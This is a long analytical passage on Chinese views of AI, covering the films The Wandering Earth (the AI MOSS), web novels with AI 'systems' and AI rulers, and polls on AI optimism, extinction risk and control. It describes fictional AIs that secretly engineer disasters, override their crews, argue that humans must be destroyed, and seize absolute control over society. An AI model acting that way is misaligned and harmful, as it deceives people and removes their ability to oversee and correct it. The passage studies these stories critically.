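During the credits, the 550W, now calling itself MOSS, tells Tu's digital copy that it was involved in all the major crises. A user review on Peliplat, *Rating C+|The Wandering Earth II*, quotes MOSS's reason, that humans must be destroyed for human civilisation to continue.

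### Obedient, mistaken or rebellious

These scenes support at least three accounts of what goes wrong with MOSS. It may be obeying orders that the humans around it hate. It may have misunderstood what people value. Or it may have aims of its own.

The first film offers good evidence that MOSS is obeying orders. MOSS cites the government's permission, and the government has given up on the Earth. Laura Trajber Waisbich writes in *The Wandering Earth*, a collection of essays edited by Liu and Rofel (2020), that the rescue teams fight on after the government has admitted defeat. When Liu Peiqiang changes the officials' minds, the appeal goes out despite MOSS's doubts. On this account Liu Peiqiang is the mutineer, and the problem is that distant officials approved a terrible plan and left a machine to carry it out. Makarov's death is consistent with this account too, since an obedient security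 system would also attack a man breaking into the control room.

The conflict can be read as a misunderstanding because MOSS and the crew share the goal of human survival. MOSS counts an ark as survival, but Liu does not, because his son and everyone else alive would be dead. Fei Dao took MOSS as an example of an AI whose values differ from people's. The prequel has a smaller version of this disagreement, when Liu applies to work on the station and the 550W asks him who in his family should get the places in the underground city. According to Peliplat's reviewer, Liu would give up his father-in-law so that his wife could look after their son. The 550W's "optimal" answer is to let the wife die, because she is already ill.

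An engineer would describe this as a problem of alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. But the human government in these films also makes cold calculations about lives. It accepted the death of half the world's population in order to move the planet, and used a lottery to decide who lived. MOSS and the officials differ only in degree, and during the Jupiter crisis they agree for a while.

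Some critics see MOSS as a rebel. Petrus Liu, who introduces the essay collection, calls it a "rogue" system with "its own secret agenda". That description fits the prequel, where MOSS secretly causes disasters, much better than the 2019 film, where it explains its plan to Liu Peiqiang and announces it to the whole world. Even in the prequel, MOSS justifies its actions by the survival of human civilisation. It seems to have decided that civilisation could survive without living people, perhaps by preserving them digitally under its rule, so its rebellion may have grown out of a misunderstood goal.

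Critics also disagree about why MOSS would cause disasters. The Conversation's *What the sci-fi blockbuster Wandering Earth II can teach us* says that MOSS pushes the Earth to the edge of destruction to test whether humans are willing to unite. *The Ignition of Species Being* says that MOSS creates threats because it has learned that people work together only against an outside threat. The essay also suggests that MOSS may have invented the danger from the Sun. It cites a trainee astronaut who asks whether the crisis is real, and captions that announce disasters before they happen, as if MOSS had written them. The confession during the credits supports the general idea, but the theory about the Sun is a guess. Captions that count down to a disaster are also a common way to build suspense.

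MOSS resembles two computers from American films, HAL 9000 and Skynet. HAL, in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is a shipboard computer with a red camera eye that kills astronauts to protect a mission, until the last of them disconnects it. MOSS has the same red eye and a similar job, and in the 2019 film it is close to a copy of HAL. Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, is a military network that starts a nuclear war when its operators try to shut it down. Gwo has said that *Terminator 2* made him want to direct science fiction, and in the prequel MOSS is closer to Skynet in scale and secrecy. But Skynet attacks people to save itself, while MOSS claims to act for humanity's sake. In the 2019 film, MOSS also has a government's support, which neither HAL nor Skynet has when it turns on people.

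### Cooperation, with China in front

Both films contrast human solidarity with the machine's calculations. In the first, crews from many countries return to a task despite calculations that it is hopeless. RADII's *The Wandering Earth* (2019) quotes MOSS's comment on such behaviour: "Never raise your hopes when asking humans to be rational." In the prequel, every country gives up its nuclear weapons to destroy the Moon. When the astronauts cannot decode the launch codes in time, 300 of them volunteer to stay behind and set off the bombs by hand. All the Chinese squadron's members over fifty volunteer first, followed by Russians, Americans, Brazilians and others.

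The prequel's last scene undermines this message. If MOSS arranged the disasters to make people cooperate, then it was partly responsible for their finest moment. The films are not against technology, since thousands of engines, many of them built by machines, save the Earth.

Many critics read the cooperation as state messaging. The state-owned China Film Group was the main producer. The foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying suggested that reporters watch *The Wandering Earth* when they asked her why a Zhang Yimou film had dropped out of the Berlin festival. The state-run China Daily presented the film as a step towards "a community with a shared destiny", a version of a slogan that Chinese diplomats often use. In *Internalization of External Propaganda*, the Taiwanese defence scholar Ya-Ying Lin groups the 2019 film with two Chinese war films. She argues that such films stir up nationalism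 and hostility to foreigners, and mainly serve to keep the Party in power at home, even though officials talk about telling China's story abroad.

Box office figures support Lin's claim about the audience, which was almost entirely Chinese. Her charge of hostility to foreigners does not fit this film well, because a Russian dies helping the Chinese hero and foreign crews help save the Earth. Chinese leadership is easier to find. Waisbich observes that the first film has no Americans and that the world government's only spokesman is a French-speaking voice. Petrus Liu sees in the film a Chinese desire for a larger role in world affairs. The novelist Chen Qiufan sees it as an ode to Chinese values and the country's growing self-confidence, according to China Film Insider's *Chen Qiufan*.

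Others object to reducing the films to propaganda. Michael O'Krent, a literary scholar quoted in Ethnic Media Services' *China's Science Fiction Writers Navigate the Widening US-China Divide*, says people often mistakenly think that Chinese science fiction is all about "showing China's muscle". A Chinese student in New York told the same outlet that the film felt close because of its feeling for home. The scholar He Weihua, cited in *The Ignition of Species Being*, argues that attachment to home, rather than trade or alliances, unites the film's world community. Viewers in China were also divided. RADII describes how critics of the government flooded Douban with one-star ratings, some admitting that they had not seen the film, while its defenders responded with five stars.

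Zeng Lu, another contributor to the essay collection, takes the ticket sales as a sign of broad public support for, or at least interest in, a larger role for China in the world. Interest is the safer conclusion, because people also went for the special effects, the star Wu Jing and a holiday outing with their families.

Most of these readings say little about MOSS. The exception is The Conversation, which links the machine to what it sees as a habit in Chinese political life of judging actions only by their consequences. MOSS would then represent official ethics rather than their opposite. The 2019 film can also be read in a way that suits Beijing, since MOSS serves a world government that has failed and Chinese rescuers put things right. In either case, regulators allowed a blockbuster in which an AI abandons humanity, less than two years after the State Council asked the media to build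 a consensus in favour of AI.

### MOSS and real machines

The first line from the film to go viral came from the trucks, not from MOSS. Their recorded warning about careful driving is that there are countless roads but safety (安全, *anquan*) comes first. RADII found it within days on navigation apps and on electronic signs along Chinese highways.

MOSS does turn up in discussions of real AI. Fudan University named a language model MOSS. A sample prompt for it, reproduced on AlphaNeural's *moss-base-7b* page, asks who directed *The Wandering Earth*, which suggests that the university chose the name deliberately and with affection for the film. *In "The Wandering Earth" Do We Encounter a Defection by MOSS?*, an article that appears to be translated from Chinese, argues in its subtitle that "intelligent command and control systems need early warning of rebellion". However, the defence ministry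 spokesman Jiang Bin cited an American film when he warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. TRT World reports him saying that the dystopia of *The Terminator* could one day come true.

Newspapers also used the prequel to promote technology. In January 2023 the Fujian paper 海峡都市报 asked scientists which of the film's inventions could become real, in an article titled *《流浪地球2》中的"硬科技"*. The article's section on AI was about a lovable robot dog. The Fudan philosopher Xu Yingjin thinks that science-fiction films in general have brought AI publicity and money, but have also given the public needless hopes and panic.

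Liu Cixin described a more gradual danger at a forum in March 2026, reported in *Science Writing Review* (2026). He said people might first hand AI repetitive and less important work, along with the power that goes with it. AI could then spread into more important decisions until it had taken over much of what humans do. The 550 computers gain their power in much the same way, one engine at a time, long before MOSS says anything about destroying humanity.

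## Artificial "systems" and AI rulers in web novels

The gradual handover of power that worries Liu Cixin is entertainment in Chinese web novels. In thousands of them, an artificial "system" runs the hero's life from the first chapter, and he becomes rich and powerful by following its instructions.

### Chapters, payments and votes

Web novelists publish their work online as serials, often a chapter or more a day. By the end of 2025 there were more than 33 million works and over half a billion readers, according to a Chinese Writers Association report covered in Xinhua's *China's online literature grows in scale, expands global reach* (2026).

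On a paid site such as Qidian (起点中文网), the opening chapters are free. If enough people follow the story, the site starts to charge for new chapters, usually a few cents or less each. Other apps charge nothing and make their money from advertising. Readers comment as new chapters appear, and their votes and purchases decide the story's place in the site's charts. The newspaper Xinmin Evening News (2020) reported that one chapter of *Spare Me, Great Lord!* (大王饶命) drew nearly 15,000 comments. The novel's author, who writes as 会说话的肘子 ("the talking pork knuckle"), told the paper that a writer's place in the charts is his rank in the industry.

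Reading fees brought in 50.21 billion yuan (about $7.3 billion) in 2025, while adaptations brought in 367.61 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's online literature market maintains robust growth in 2025* (2026). Platforms therefore have good reason to favour stories that will also work on screen.

Platforms screen serials, and their editors also get involved before publication. Editors and the author discarded four drafts of *The First Order*, a novel discussed below, before it reached readers. Officials also influence what gets written by praising certain novels. Han Moyong (2024) notes in *网络现实主义及其反思*, an article on realism in web fiction, that since 2015 the press regulator and the Writers Association have run a yearly selection of outstanding web novels, which has favoured realistic subjects.

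Writers track their readership from day to day. Xinmin Weekly (2026) describes how He Shou (鹤守) nearly gave up when only 500 people had bookmarked his book. He carried on after his editor pointed out that more than 230 of them were reading every new chapter, an unusually high share. When his figures drop during a weak stretch of plot, he goes from 8,000 characters a day to 20,000 and publishes four or five days of story at once. He reasons that readers will leave if they dislike the story for several days running, but will return the next morning out of habit if they get through the bad part in one day. He has since complained of mental exhaustion. Ji Yueren (季越人), whose novel averages 100,000 paying readers a chapter, refuses to look at the data, though the staff who handle his book tell him when complaints get loud.

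Software can write without tiring, which makes AI-written fiction both a problem and an opportunity for the platforms. A site that sells chapters by length is in trouble if anyone can generate them for almost nothing, because readers would have to search longer for something worth paying for. The companies prefer to talk about the opportunity. In 中文在线's *2025 年年度报告* (2026), the annual report of a listed web-fiction company known in English as COL, the chairman's office told shareholders that the content industry had gone from "panic" about AI to "embrace" within a year. COL had a commercial interest in sounding optimistic, since it had by then made several hundred comic dramas with AI and was applying to list its shares in Hong Kong. To show how fast AI was improving, it quoted a figure from the AI Futures Project, an American group better known for warning about superhuman AI. Machines already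 do much of the translating, and the overseas platform WebNovel added more than 10,000 AI-translated novels in 2025. The literary scholar Zhang Wei (2025), in *算法传播与文学权力的"数字"重构*, is more worried than COL and thinks that opaque algorithms may come to challenge human autonomy in making literature.

### The voice in the hero's head

System novels (系统流) follow a convention, illustrated here with an invented example. A delivery rider with debts is knocked off his scooter and wakes to a voice that only he can hear. It says that the system has bound itself to him, its "host" (宿主). A panel appears, listing his strength, intelligence and points, all of them low. The voice tells him to make a restaurant owner who cheated him pay up before midnight. If he succeeds, he will earn fifty points to spend on skills in the system's shop. If he fails, he will lose his sense of taste for a week. He succeeds,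 buys the ability to box, and gets a harder task. Several hundred chapters later he may be the most powerful man alive, and the author may never explain who built the system or what it was for.

The hero has very little control over the system. He cannot remove it or see how it works, and he is punished if he refuses a task. Under China's 2021 ethical norms he could refuse or halt it, so the system would violate them. It also reverses the usual aim of alignment by adjusting the person to the machine. Yet the story presents the system as good luck, because obeying it gives the hero power over everyone else. He may also learn to cheat it, befriend it or take it over.

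The device's obvious source is computer games, where its points, levels and shops come from. Han finds marks of gamification even in realistic web novels about ordinary life. In a later article on web fiction as a kind of database (网络文学的数据库形式及其美学转向), Han (2026) argues that authors build genre novels by recombining invented settings and modules. A system is a convenient module because it can be added to a story about cooking as easily as to one about war, and it supplies the next chapter's plot.

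The comparison with work is looser. Qiu Xiaodan, in *网络文学的"平台—算法—资本"三维结构*, calls platform literature a new genre with the platform's algorithms built into it, because the algorithms' targets and data shape what people write. Zhang compares the way computer networks sort and place literature to a digital "panopticon", a prison in which the inmates can always be watched. Hu (胡, 2026), in *Multi-tiered crowdsourcing and organizational embeddedness*, studies how platforms, studios and writers divide the labour. All three study how web fiction is made and distributed, and they don't prove that readers see their boss in the hero's system. But the resemblance is clear in He Shou's case. He works to daily targets, can see how he is doing from a number, and earns a recommendation from the site when the number is good.

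One large difference is that the fictional system always gives the promised reward. In *The Name of the Game is Self-Cultivation*, Leonard summarises an argument by Zhange Ni, a scholar of religion, about a neighbouring genre in which heroes train to become immortal. Ni thinks the genre's enormous popularity is partly a response to the inequality that markets have produced in China. If that also holds for system novels, readers may like them because the system is harsh but reliable. They could enjoy that in fiction and still hate the app that schedules their shifts.

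Some authors do show these systems harming people. In *Deep Space: The Wandering Fleet* (深空之流浪舰队, 2019), an assessment system for "transcendents" makes people think faster and more clearly. *中国网络科幻小说的机器人叙事与伦理构建* (Bao and Chen, 2024), a survey of robots in Chinese web science fiction, describes how the improved people grow steadily colder and lose all pleasure in being human. They come to reason like the machine that graded them, though nobody attacks them. Hao Jingfang fears the same change in her printed stories.

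### Crystal computers and immortals

*Forty Millenniums of Cultivation* (修真四万年, 2015) belongs to the genre that Ni studied. "Cultivation" is a fictional practice derived from Daoist alchemy, in which characters refine body and mind until they can live forever. Many writers in the genre treat cultivation as compatible with modern science, or even ahead of it. *Forty Millenniums*, written under the pen name 卧牛真人, combines the two, so people fight with the help of crystal computers. Another helper is the puji beast (噗叽兽), half spirit animal and half drone, which Bao and Chen consider unique to Chinese web fiction.

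Bao and Chen class the crystal computers as military machines, successors to the exoskeleton and the implanted chip. They explain that people can control most machines of this kind because the machines have not developed a complete intelligence. As with any weapon, the danger depends on who has it. A crystal computer is part of the fighter's equipment, so nobody needs to destroy it or negotiate with it.

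Two gadgets are little evidence for judging a very long novel. The fullest academic treatment is a chapter by Hua Li, a historian of Chinese science fiction, in *Chinese Science Fiction* (edited by Song, Isaacson and Li, 2024). She calls the book a "cyber novel" and focuses on information, the body and humanism rather than on the gadgets. Those subjects suit a cultivation story, in which the hero rebuilds himself stage by stage on the way to immortality. This raises the question of how much of a person can be replaced or improved before he stops being a person, and it would do so even if every computer in the book followed its instructions.

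Tencent released an animated version of the novel in October 2022, and the fan blogger Alexius (2022) reported in *Top 10 Chinese Anime Like Forty Millenniums of Cultivation* that it had caught the attention of many viewers. Alexius describes it as action and fantasy with a bit of science fiction, so its fans may not have been attracted by the computers.

### An AI that gives up power

In *The First Order* (第一序列, 2019), the same author's next novel after *Spare Me, Great Lord!*, an AI does come to rule. It is named Zero (零) and has a feminine personality. The story follows a young man called Ren Xiaosu after a nuclear winter, as humans who have lost control of the world try to restore order through repeated crises.

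In the ending, as Bao and Chen describe it, Zero gains an absolute advantage over human society and full control of it, then chooses to give up that control. It copies all its data into a newborn AI called One (壹) and asks Ren Xiaosu and his wife, Yang Xiaojin, to raise One, hoping it will be able to live in peace with people. In the sequel, *夜的命名术* (2021), One has its own personality and has become a good AI that develops alongside humanity.

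Humanity survives because Zero, its AI ruler, changes its mind, not because people destroy or outwit it. This is a dreadful safety plan, because by the time Zero makes its choice, people can't force a different one. The plan for One is more interesting because it applies the remedy in the early years, before the AI is powerful, and makes two particular people responsible. Fei Dao had compared humans and AI to parent and child, and One's story is built on that comparison. Bao and Chen admire the result, saying both that human ethics has tamed One and that One has gone beyond a human-centred view of the world. These claims are hard to reconcile, because an AI that has really outgrown its parents' values might not stay tame.

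Other web novels in their survey end differently:

- In *地球纪元* (2015), an army of robots invades, and humans defeat it by strategy and careful reasoning.
- In *文明* (2004), a superintelligent machine explains that it will live in peace with any civilisation that doesn't obstruct its development and will destroy those that do. After a long contest it signs a peace treaty with humanity and goes off to wander the universe, taking the Earth with it.
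- In *寻找人类* (2002), two machines called Father and Prototype preserve the genes of humans and another species, but also fence their charges in and try to impose a social order on them. War breaks out because the protected species grow suspicious, and the machines fight in self-defence.

The closest match to the policy debate is *千年回溯* (2019). Humans facing an alien invasion develop AI too far and rely on it too much. One of their AIs, Lei (镭, "radium"), awakens and goes out of control, which Bao and Chen call *shikong* (失控). Facing two enemies, humanity comes close to extinction. The hero, Chen Feng, repeatedly negotiates and struggles with Lei until it becomes an ally named Fanxing (繁星, "starry sky"), with human feelings and a personality much like his girlfriend's. The disaster starts with a race against an enemy, as many people who worry about real AI expect, but the solution, an AI that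 learns to love, comes from romance fiction.

Bao and Chen argue that Western stories about robots lean towards pessimism, partly for religious reasons, while Chinese web novels stress cooperation and seldom show robots in evil rebellion. They attribute this to China's late and interrupted modernisation, which they say left people confident in technology and inclined to underestimate its dangers. But a page earlier they state that conflict, hostility and war between humans and machines are the mainstream of the genre, and their examples support this. In those examples, though, the machine often gives up its hostility in the end, which Bao and Chen describe as accepting robots into a "community of common destiny" (命运共同体). The phrase is a diplomatic slogan, and they may have used it more because of the habits of academic writing in China than because of anything in the novels.

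These plots are more persuasive about who is to blame. In most of them, people cause the trouble themselves, by building AI too fast or by treating a thinking being badly. In *永生世界* (2022), an AI nanny kills after her employers refuse to accept her as human.

### What readers can be shown to think

Research on these novels is limited. Bao and Chen discuss about twenty of 33 million web novels, and they chose those twenty because they feature robots, so their survey cannot show how common such stories are or how most of them end. They also did not ask readers about the novels.

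Sales figures and viewer comments don't show whether audiences expect a machine to take over. *The First Order* topped Qidian's bestseller chart on the day it went on sale, but its buyers were following an author they liked, and Zero's abdication was still hundreds of chapters away. On BingeSenpai, a database of animated series, a few viewers of the screen version praise its hilarious hero and a mysterious world in which corporations and governments compete.

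Even a reader who wept over Zero might not believe in anything like it. Zhou Xingjie (2019), who studies how web-novel readers put themselves in the hero's place, starts from what philosophers call the paradox of fiction. People feel pity and fear for characters they know are invented. These feelings seem to require believing that the characters exist, but readers don't believe that. These claims can't all be true. Zhou mentions a soldier who fired at an actor for playing a cruel landlord, but most people can feel strongly about a character without acting as if the character were real.

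Popular titles are better evidence of which stories authors and editors expected a large audience to pay for, and which ones passed the platform's screening. In 2019, a story about an AI ruling the human race was acceptable on both counts, at least if it had a kind ending.

One web novel does have a link to what its readers believe. In *The Morning Star of Lingao*, a collectively written epic, 500 modern Chinese people travel back in time and start building an industrial society. *First, Dig the Latrines*, by afraw, describes the community around the novel, known as the "Industrial Party", which is a current of opinion rather than a real party. Its members want to rethink technology and politics on scientific principles, and the novel draws in new members. afraw compares them to the readers of LessWrong, an American forum where many people first came to worry about AI. However, the *Lingao*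 readers gathered around factories and engineering, and the main author discussed machines as capable as people only when an interviewer asked.

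## What opinion polls say about Chinese hopes and fears of AI

In the large cross-national polls, Chinese respondents are among the most hopeful in the world about AI, and far more hopeful than Americans. But pollsters have rarely asked them about catastrophe or human control of AI, and most of the Chinese respondents live in cities and use the internet.

### Benefits, trust and use

The best-known comparison comes from the AI Monitor, a yearly survey by the international polling company Ipsos. Ipsos asks adults in about thirty countries whether they agree that products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks". In 2025 more than 85% of Chinese respondents agreed, compared with fewer than 45% of Americans, according to an essay by Zilan Qian in the magazine Asterisk. Both shares have risen since 2022, when they were 78% and 35%.

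Qian took the 2025 figures from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI that reprints the Ipsos results. The Chinese number is less well documented than the others. Stanford HAI describes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from 21 March to 4 April 2025. According to a footnote, Ipsos provided the Chinese data but may not have included them in its own reports. The chart on trust in government lists 30 countries, and China isn't one of them. Ipsos probably surveyed China separately, so the size of the Chinese sample is unclear.

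That chart does not include China. In the United States, 31% of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share on the chart, while in Singapore 81% did. A Chinese figure might help explain Chinese optimism, since people may worry less about a technology if they think officials can control it. Ipsos may have left the question out in China because it was politically sensitive.

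The wording about benefits also has limits. "Products and services" brings to mind translation apps and chatbots, so a person could agree with the statement and still believe that a much more powerful AI might one day escape human control.

In Ipsos's 2025 survey, China and Indonesia had the highest shares of people excited about AI products, and fewer than half in each country were nervous. In China 78% expected AI to save them time, compared with 56% worldwide. Chinese respondents were also more positive than most about AI's effect on their own jobs and on the job market. In the United States, 67% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. *Asia leads the world in AI optimism* (2026), which covers Ipsos's latest round, reports that half of AI users in China don't check the AI's work.

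A second much-quoted comparison comes from a 2025 online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Qian reports that 73% of Chinese respondents were willing to trust AI at work, compared with 52% of Americans, and that 88% intentionally used it, compared with 48%. The survey measured trust by asking whether people relied on AI's output when making decisions and whether they were comfortable giving it the information it needed, which is closer to measuring willingness to delegate than belief that AI is safe.

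In the United States, slightly more people trusted AI than used it, but in China the share who used it was 15 percentage points higher than the share who trusted it. If both Chinese figures describe the same employees, at least 15% of them used AI at work without being willing to trust it. Some may have had little choice, since Chinese employees also reported some of the strongest employer support for AI.

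### Falling optimism in Chinese cities

Comparing surveys from different years can show whether people are becoming more or less hopeful about AI. *Cognition and Empowerment* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) compares two by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, which surveyed 4,000 people in July 2019 and 5,000 in July 2023. Both surveys covered adult internet users in twenty cities, with quotas set so that each city's sample matched its population. The researchers asked people how far they agreed with statements and converted the answers to a score out of 100.

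Between the two surveys, agreement with "I am optimistic about AI" fell, and agreement with "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points. Interest in AI dropped from 67.5 to 59.8. Agreement with "I am anxious about not keeping up with technological development" also rose, especially among people over 35 and those without a degree. Worry about losing one's own job to AI was common but not overwhelming, averaging about 45, and was somewhat higher among the young and the less educated.

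Yang and Zhang describe the change as a shift from blind enthusiasm to a calmer and more rational attitude, but their data show only that people became less enthusiastic. AI fraud was an obvious cause of some of the new worry. In May 2023 police publicised a case in Fuzhou in which fraudsters used AI to take 4.3 million yuan from a businessman in ten minutes. AI-assisted telephone fraud was the recent AI news that respondents in 2023 had followed most, at 49.4%.

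Respondents also became less sure that Chinese AI is among the best in the world, with agreement falling from about 70 points to 60. Yang and Zhang attribute this to the American systems ChatGPT and Sora, but OpenAI did not announce Sora until February 2024, seven months after the second survey.

These results seem to conflict with Ipsos's finding that Chinese optimism about AI rose between 2022 and 2025. Both could be right, because people can become less excited about AI in general and still think its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The surveys also cover periods that barely overlap, and Ipsos did its 2025 fieldwork about two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek had impressed the world with a cheap and capable model. A third academy survey with the same questions would help resolve the apparent conflict.

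### Extinction, pauses and surveillance

In April 2024 two researchers affiliated with Peking University asked more pointed questions of 518 students there and 510 at Tsinghua University. These are China's two most prestigious universities, and many of their graduates will go on to influential jobs. The researchers recruited through online forums that only current students can enter, and paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan.

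About 80% of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed. Women were a little less positive than men (76% against 83%). Several of the questions came from American polls, mostly ones that YouGov and the research group Rethink Priorities had run about a year earlier.

| Question | Chinese students, 2024 | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Should developers of large AI systems pause for six months? | 35% for, 43% against | YouGov: 58–61% for, 19–23% against. Rethink Priorities: 51% for, 25% against |
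| Could AI cause human extinction? | 17% agree, 64% disagree | YouGov: 44% very or somewhat likely |
| Will AI become more intelligent than people? | 50% agree, 33% disagree | Rethink Priorities: 67% at least moderately likely |
| Should the government regulate AI? | 85% agree, 6% disagree | Rethink Priorities: 70% for, 21% against |

The students look less worried than Americans on the first two rows, but this compares elite young people with the whole adult population. American students at Stanford or MIT would have been a fairer comparison. The pause letter, which called in March 2023 for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems, was also a year old by the time of the student survey.

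Support for regulation, at 85%, was the survey's strongest result, and the researchers thought it unusual for people to be both so optimistic about AI and so keen on regulating it. But another American poll, by Harris and MITRE in November 2022, found 82% in favour of regulation. The 85% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people in China would tell a pollster that the government should regulate anything at all. When asked, one of the researchers said they had never seen such a question in a Chinese poll and suspected it was slightly taboo.

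When asked to rank the most likely causes of human extinction, the students put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans had also put AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question, so the ranking isn't good evidence that Chinese students are unusually complacent. When the students ranked only the risks of AI, surveillance received the most first-place votes, with 27%, and existential risk received the second most. A minority of students therefore took extinction from AI very seriously, while most dismissed it.

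The students were more worried about AI in daily life than one would expect from the headline figure. Only 49% said they had little or no worry about it, and 31% were worried. When Rethink Priorities used the same wording with American adults, 72% had little or no worry.

Of these future officials and engineers, 60.7% disagreed that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 26% agreed. Those who disagreed may have done so simply because supporting cooperation seemed polite.

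In 2023, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a research group in Beijing, polled people in China about the pause letter. Of the respondents, 27.4% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Another 5.65% wanted to pause all research on large models for six months. If respondents had to choose one option, about a third favoured some kind of pause, almost the same share as among the students a year later. Far more, 90.81%, agreed that every large model used in social services should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance.

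Supporting a pause means accepting an obvious sacrifice, which supporting a framework does not. American polls have the same weakness, but a majority of Americans still supported a pause. The two countries probably do differ on this question, though nobody has measured the difference with matching samples.

### To control AI or to connect with it

None of these polls asked how much control people should have over AI. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) put that question to Chinese, European American and African American respondents in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*. They started from a theory in cultural psychology that distinguishes two ideas of the self. People with an "independent" idea see themselves as separate from their surroundings and want to act on them, while people with an "interdependent" idea see themselves as connected to their surroundings and adjust to them. Earlier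 research had associated European Americans mostly with the first idea, Chinese people with the second and African Americans with both. If people think of AI as part of their surroundings, Chinese respondents would be expected to care less than European Americans about controlling it and more about connecting with it.

A pilot study tested the assumption behind this prediction. Respondents saw seven pictures of a person and an environment joined by two arrows of varying size, and chose the one closest to their ideal. The pictures ran from 1, where the environment strongly influences the person, to 7, where the person strongly influences the environment. European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese respondents 3.62. Each group had between 121 and 131 members.

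For the main study, Ge and colleagues recruited 440 new people online and kept the 348 who passed attention checks: 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese. The Americans answered in English and the Chinese in Chinese. Each person read about one of six imaginary future AIs, chosen at random. These AIs managed homes or people's well-being, helped teams or learners, protected wildlife, or found errors on an assembly line. Respondents then rated how important it was "for people to have control over" what the AI does and how important it was to have "a sense of connection" with it.

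Next they described their ideal AI by choosing between nine pairs of options. One option in each pair gave the AI more of what Ge and colleagues call "capacities to influence", such as feelings, a physical body, spontaneity or autonomy. The last column of the table gives eta squared, the share of the variation in answers that is associated with a person's cultural group.

| Average answer | Chinese | African American | European American | Eta squared |
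|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.08 | 4.21 | 0.05 |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 3.81 | 3.13 | 2.61 | 0.17 |
| AI's capacities to influence (1–2) | 1.68 | 1.36 | 1.24 | 0.33 |

The prediction held, but the effect on control was small. Cultural group accounted for only 5% of the variation, and the Chinese and European American respondents differed by about half a standard deviation, so the two groups overlapped a great deal. Ge and colleagues point out that the Chinese respondents still wanted control over AI, and their score of 3.72 out of 5 is well above the middle of the scale. The wish for control and the wish for connection had only a weak negative correlation (about −0.24), so many people wanted both.

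The differences were much larger for the ideal AI. Respondents chose between paired options scored 1 or 2, so the averages convert directly into percentages. Among the Chinese respondents, 82% preferred an AI with feelings and emotions, compared with 24% of the European Americans. For an AI with autonomy, the figures were 76% and 28%. In China, 52% preferred an AI that deals with people on its own terms, compared with 20% in each of the American groups.

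That last figure may be less alarming than it looks to someone worried about loss of control, because the question was about an ideal AI, and people who imagine an ideal machine with a will of its own presumably imagine a good will. Ge and colleagues did not ask whether people should be able to switch the AI off, or what should happen if it disobeyed. The options that give the AI more influence also tend to describe a more impressive product, one that "has" things the other lacks, and some respondents may have chosen them for that reason alone.

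The samples differed in more than culture. About 70% of the Chinese respondents were men, compared with 46% of the European Americans. The Chinese respondents were also nearly nine years younger on average and placed themselves higher on the income scale. When Ge and colleagues adjusted for gender, age, income and familiarity with AI, the gap between Chinese and European Americans in the wish for control shrank only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.44 points. The gap between Chinese and African Americans was then barely statistically significant. All these factors together explained about 5% of the variation in the wish for control, so most of it was between individuals within each group.

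They also tested whether the wishes for control and connection explain why the groups wanted different kinds of AI. The two wishes together accounted for a little under half of the difference between Chinese and European Americans, and connection mattered more than twice as much as control. This fits the theory but doesn't show causation, because people answered all the questions in one sitting. Someone who likes the idea of an emotional AI might say that control matters less for that reason.

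Ge and colleagues call their findings preliminary and list small samples and new, little-tested measures among the study's limits. They also did not observe how people behave with real AI products. They still suggest that designers should move beyond relationships based on control, perhaps by building AIs that have "needs" of their own. The data only weakly support that advice, because all three groups rated control as important.

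### Looking for the same result elsewhere

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication with new Chinese and American samples. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says that studies comparing what people in different cultures want from AI "remain scarce", and that most of the available evidence is about attitudes and trust instead. A few studies overlap with parts of the result.

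The wish for connection has the best support. *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots*, by Folk and colleagues, reports two studies with 1,659 participants. The first compared students of East Asian and European heritage at a Canadian university, and the second adults in China, Japan and the United States. The East Asian participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more and were more comfortable with people bonding with one. They were also more likely to see human qualities in technology, which statistically accounted for the difference. PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* adds that among the East Asian students, those born outside Canada looked forward to talking to a chatbot more than those born there. This suggests upbringing or experience matters, though greater exposure to robots and chatbots could be part of the reason.

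An analysis of roughly a million social-media posts about chatbots and voice assistants found a pattern similar to that in the surveys. Chinese users wrote about these products mainly as a source of pleasure and mostly with positive emotions, while Americans treated them as tools and had mixed feelings. People who post online aren't trying to please an interviewer, although censors in China may remove some of what they write.

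There is much less polling on control. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) asked 60 people in China and 52 in Germany to rate things that AI might do within ten years. For AI making independent decisions, the average rating was positive in China (33%) and negative in Germany (−24%). This fits the Chinese preference for autonomous AI in the American study. But the Chinese respondents disliked the idea of AI deciding whom to hire, promote or dismiss, and rated it slightly lower than the Germans did. They may accept independent AI in general but object when it has power over their own careers, though this is a guess with so few respondents.

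### The "last bus"

Qian doubts that high poll scores for AI in China simply reflect enthusiasm. Qian thinks many Chinese people embrace AI because they are afraid of being left behind, a fear that goes back to the 1990s.

In the late 1990s the state restructured or closed many of its loss-making enterprises under the slogan 减员增效, "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". By the end of 1999 more than 24 million people had lost jobs in the state sector. The industrial north-east suffered most. In Tiexi, a district of Shenyang, factories laid off half of the 300,000 industrial workers. Laid-off workers had depended on their work unit (单位, *danwei*) for housing, medical care, pensions and their children's schools as well as wages. The government set up retraining centres and a minimum income, but the money was often too little or never arrived.

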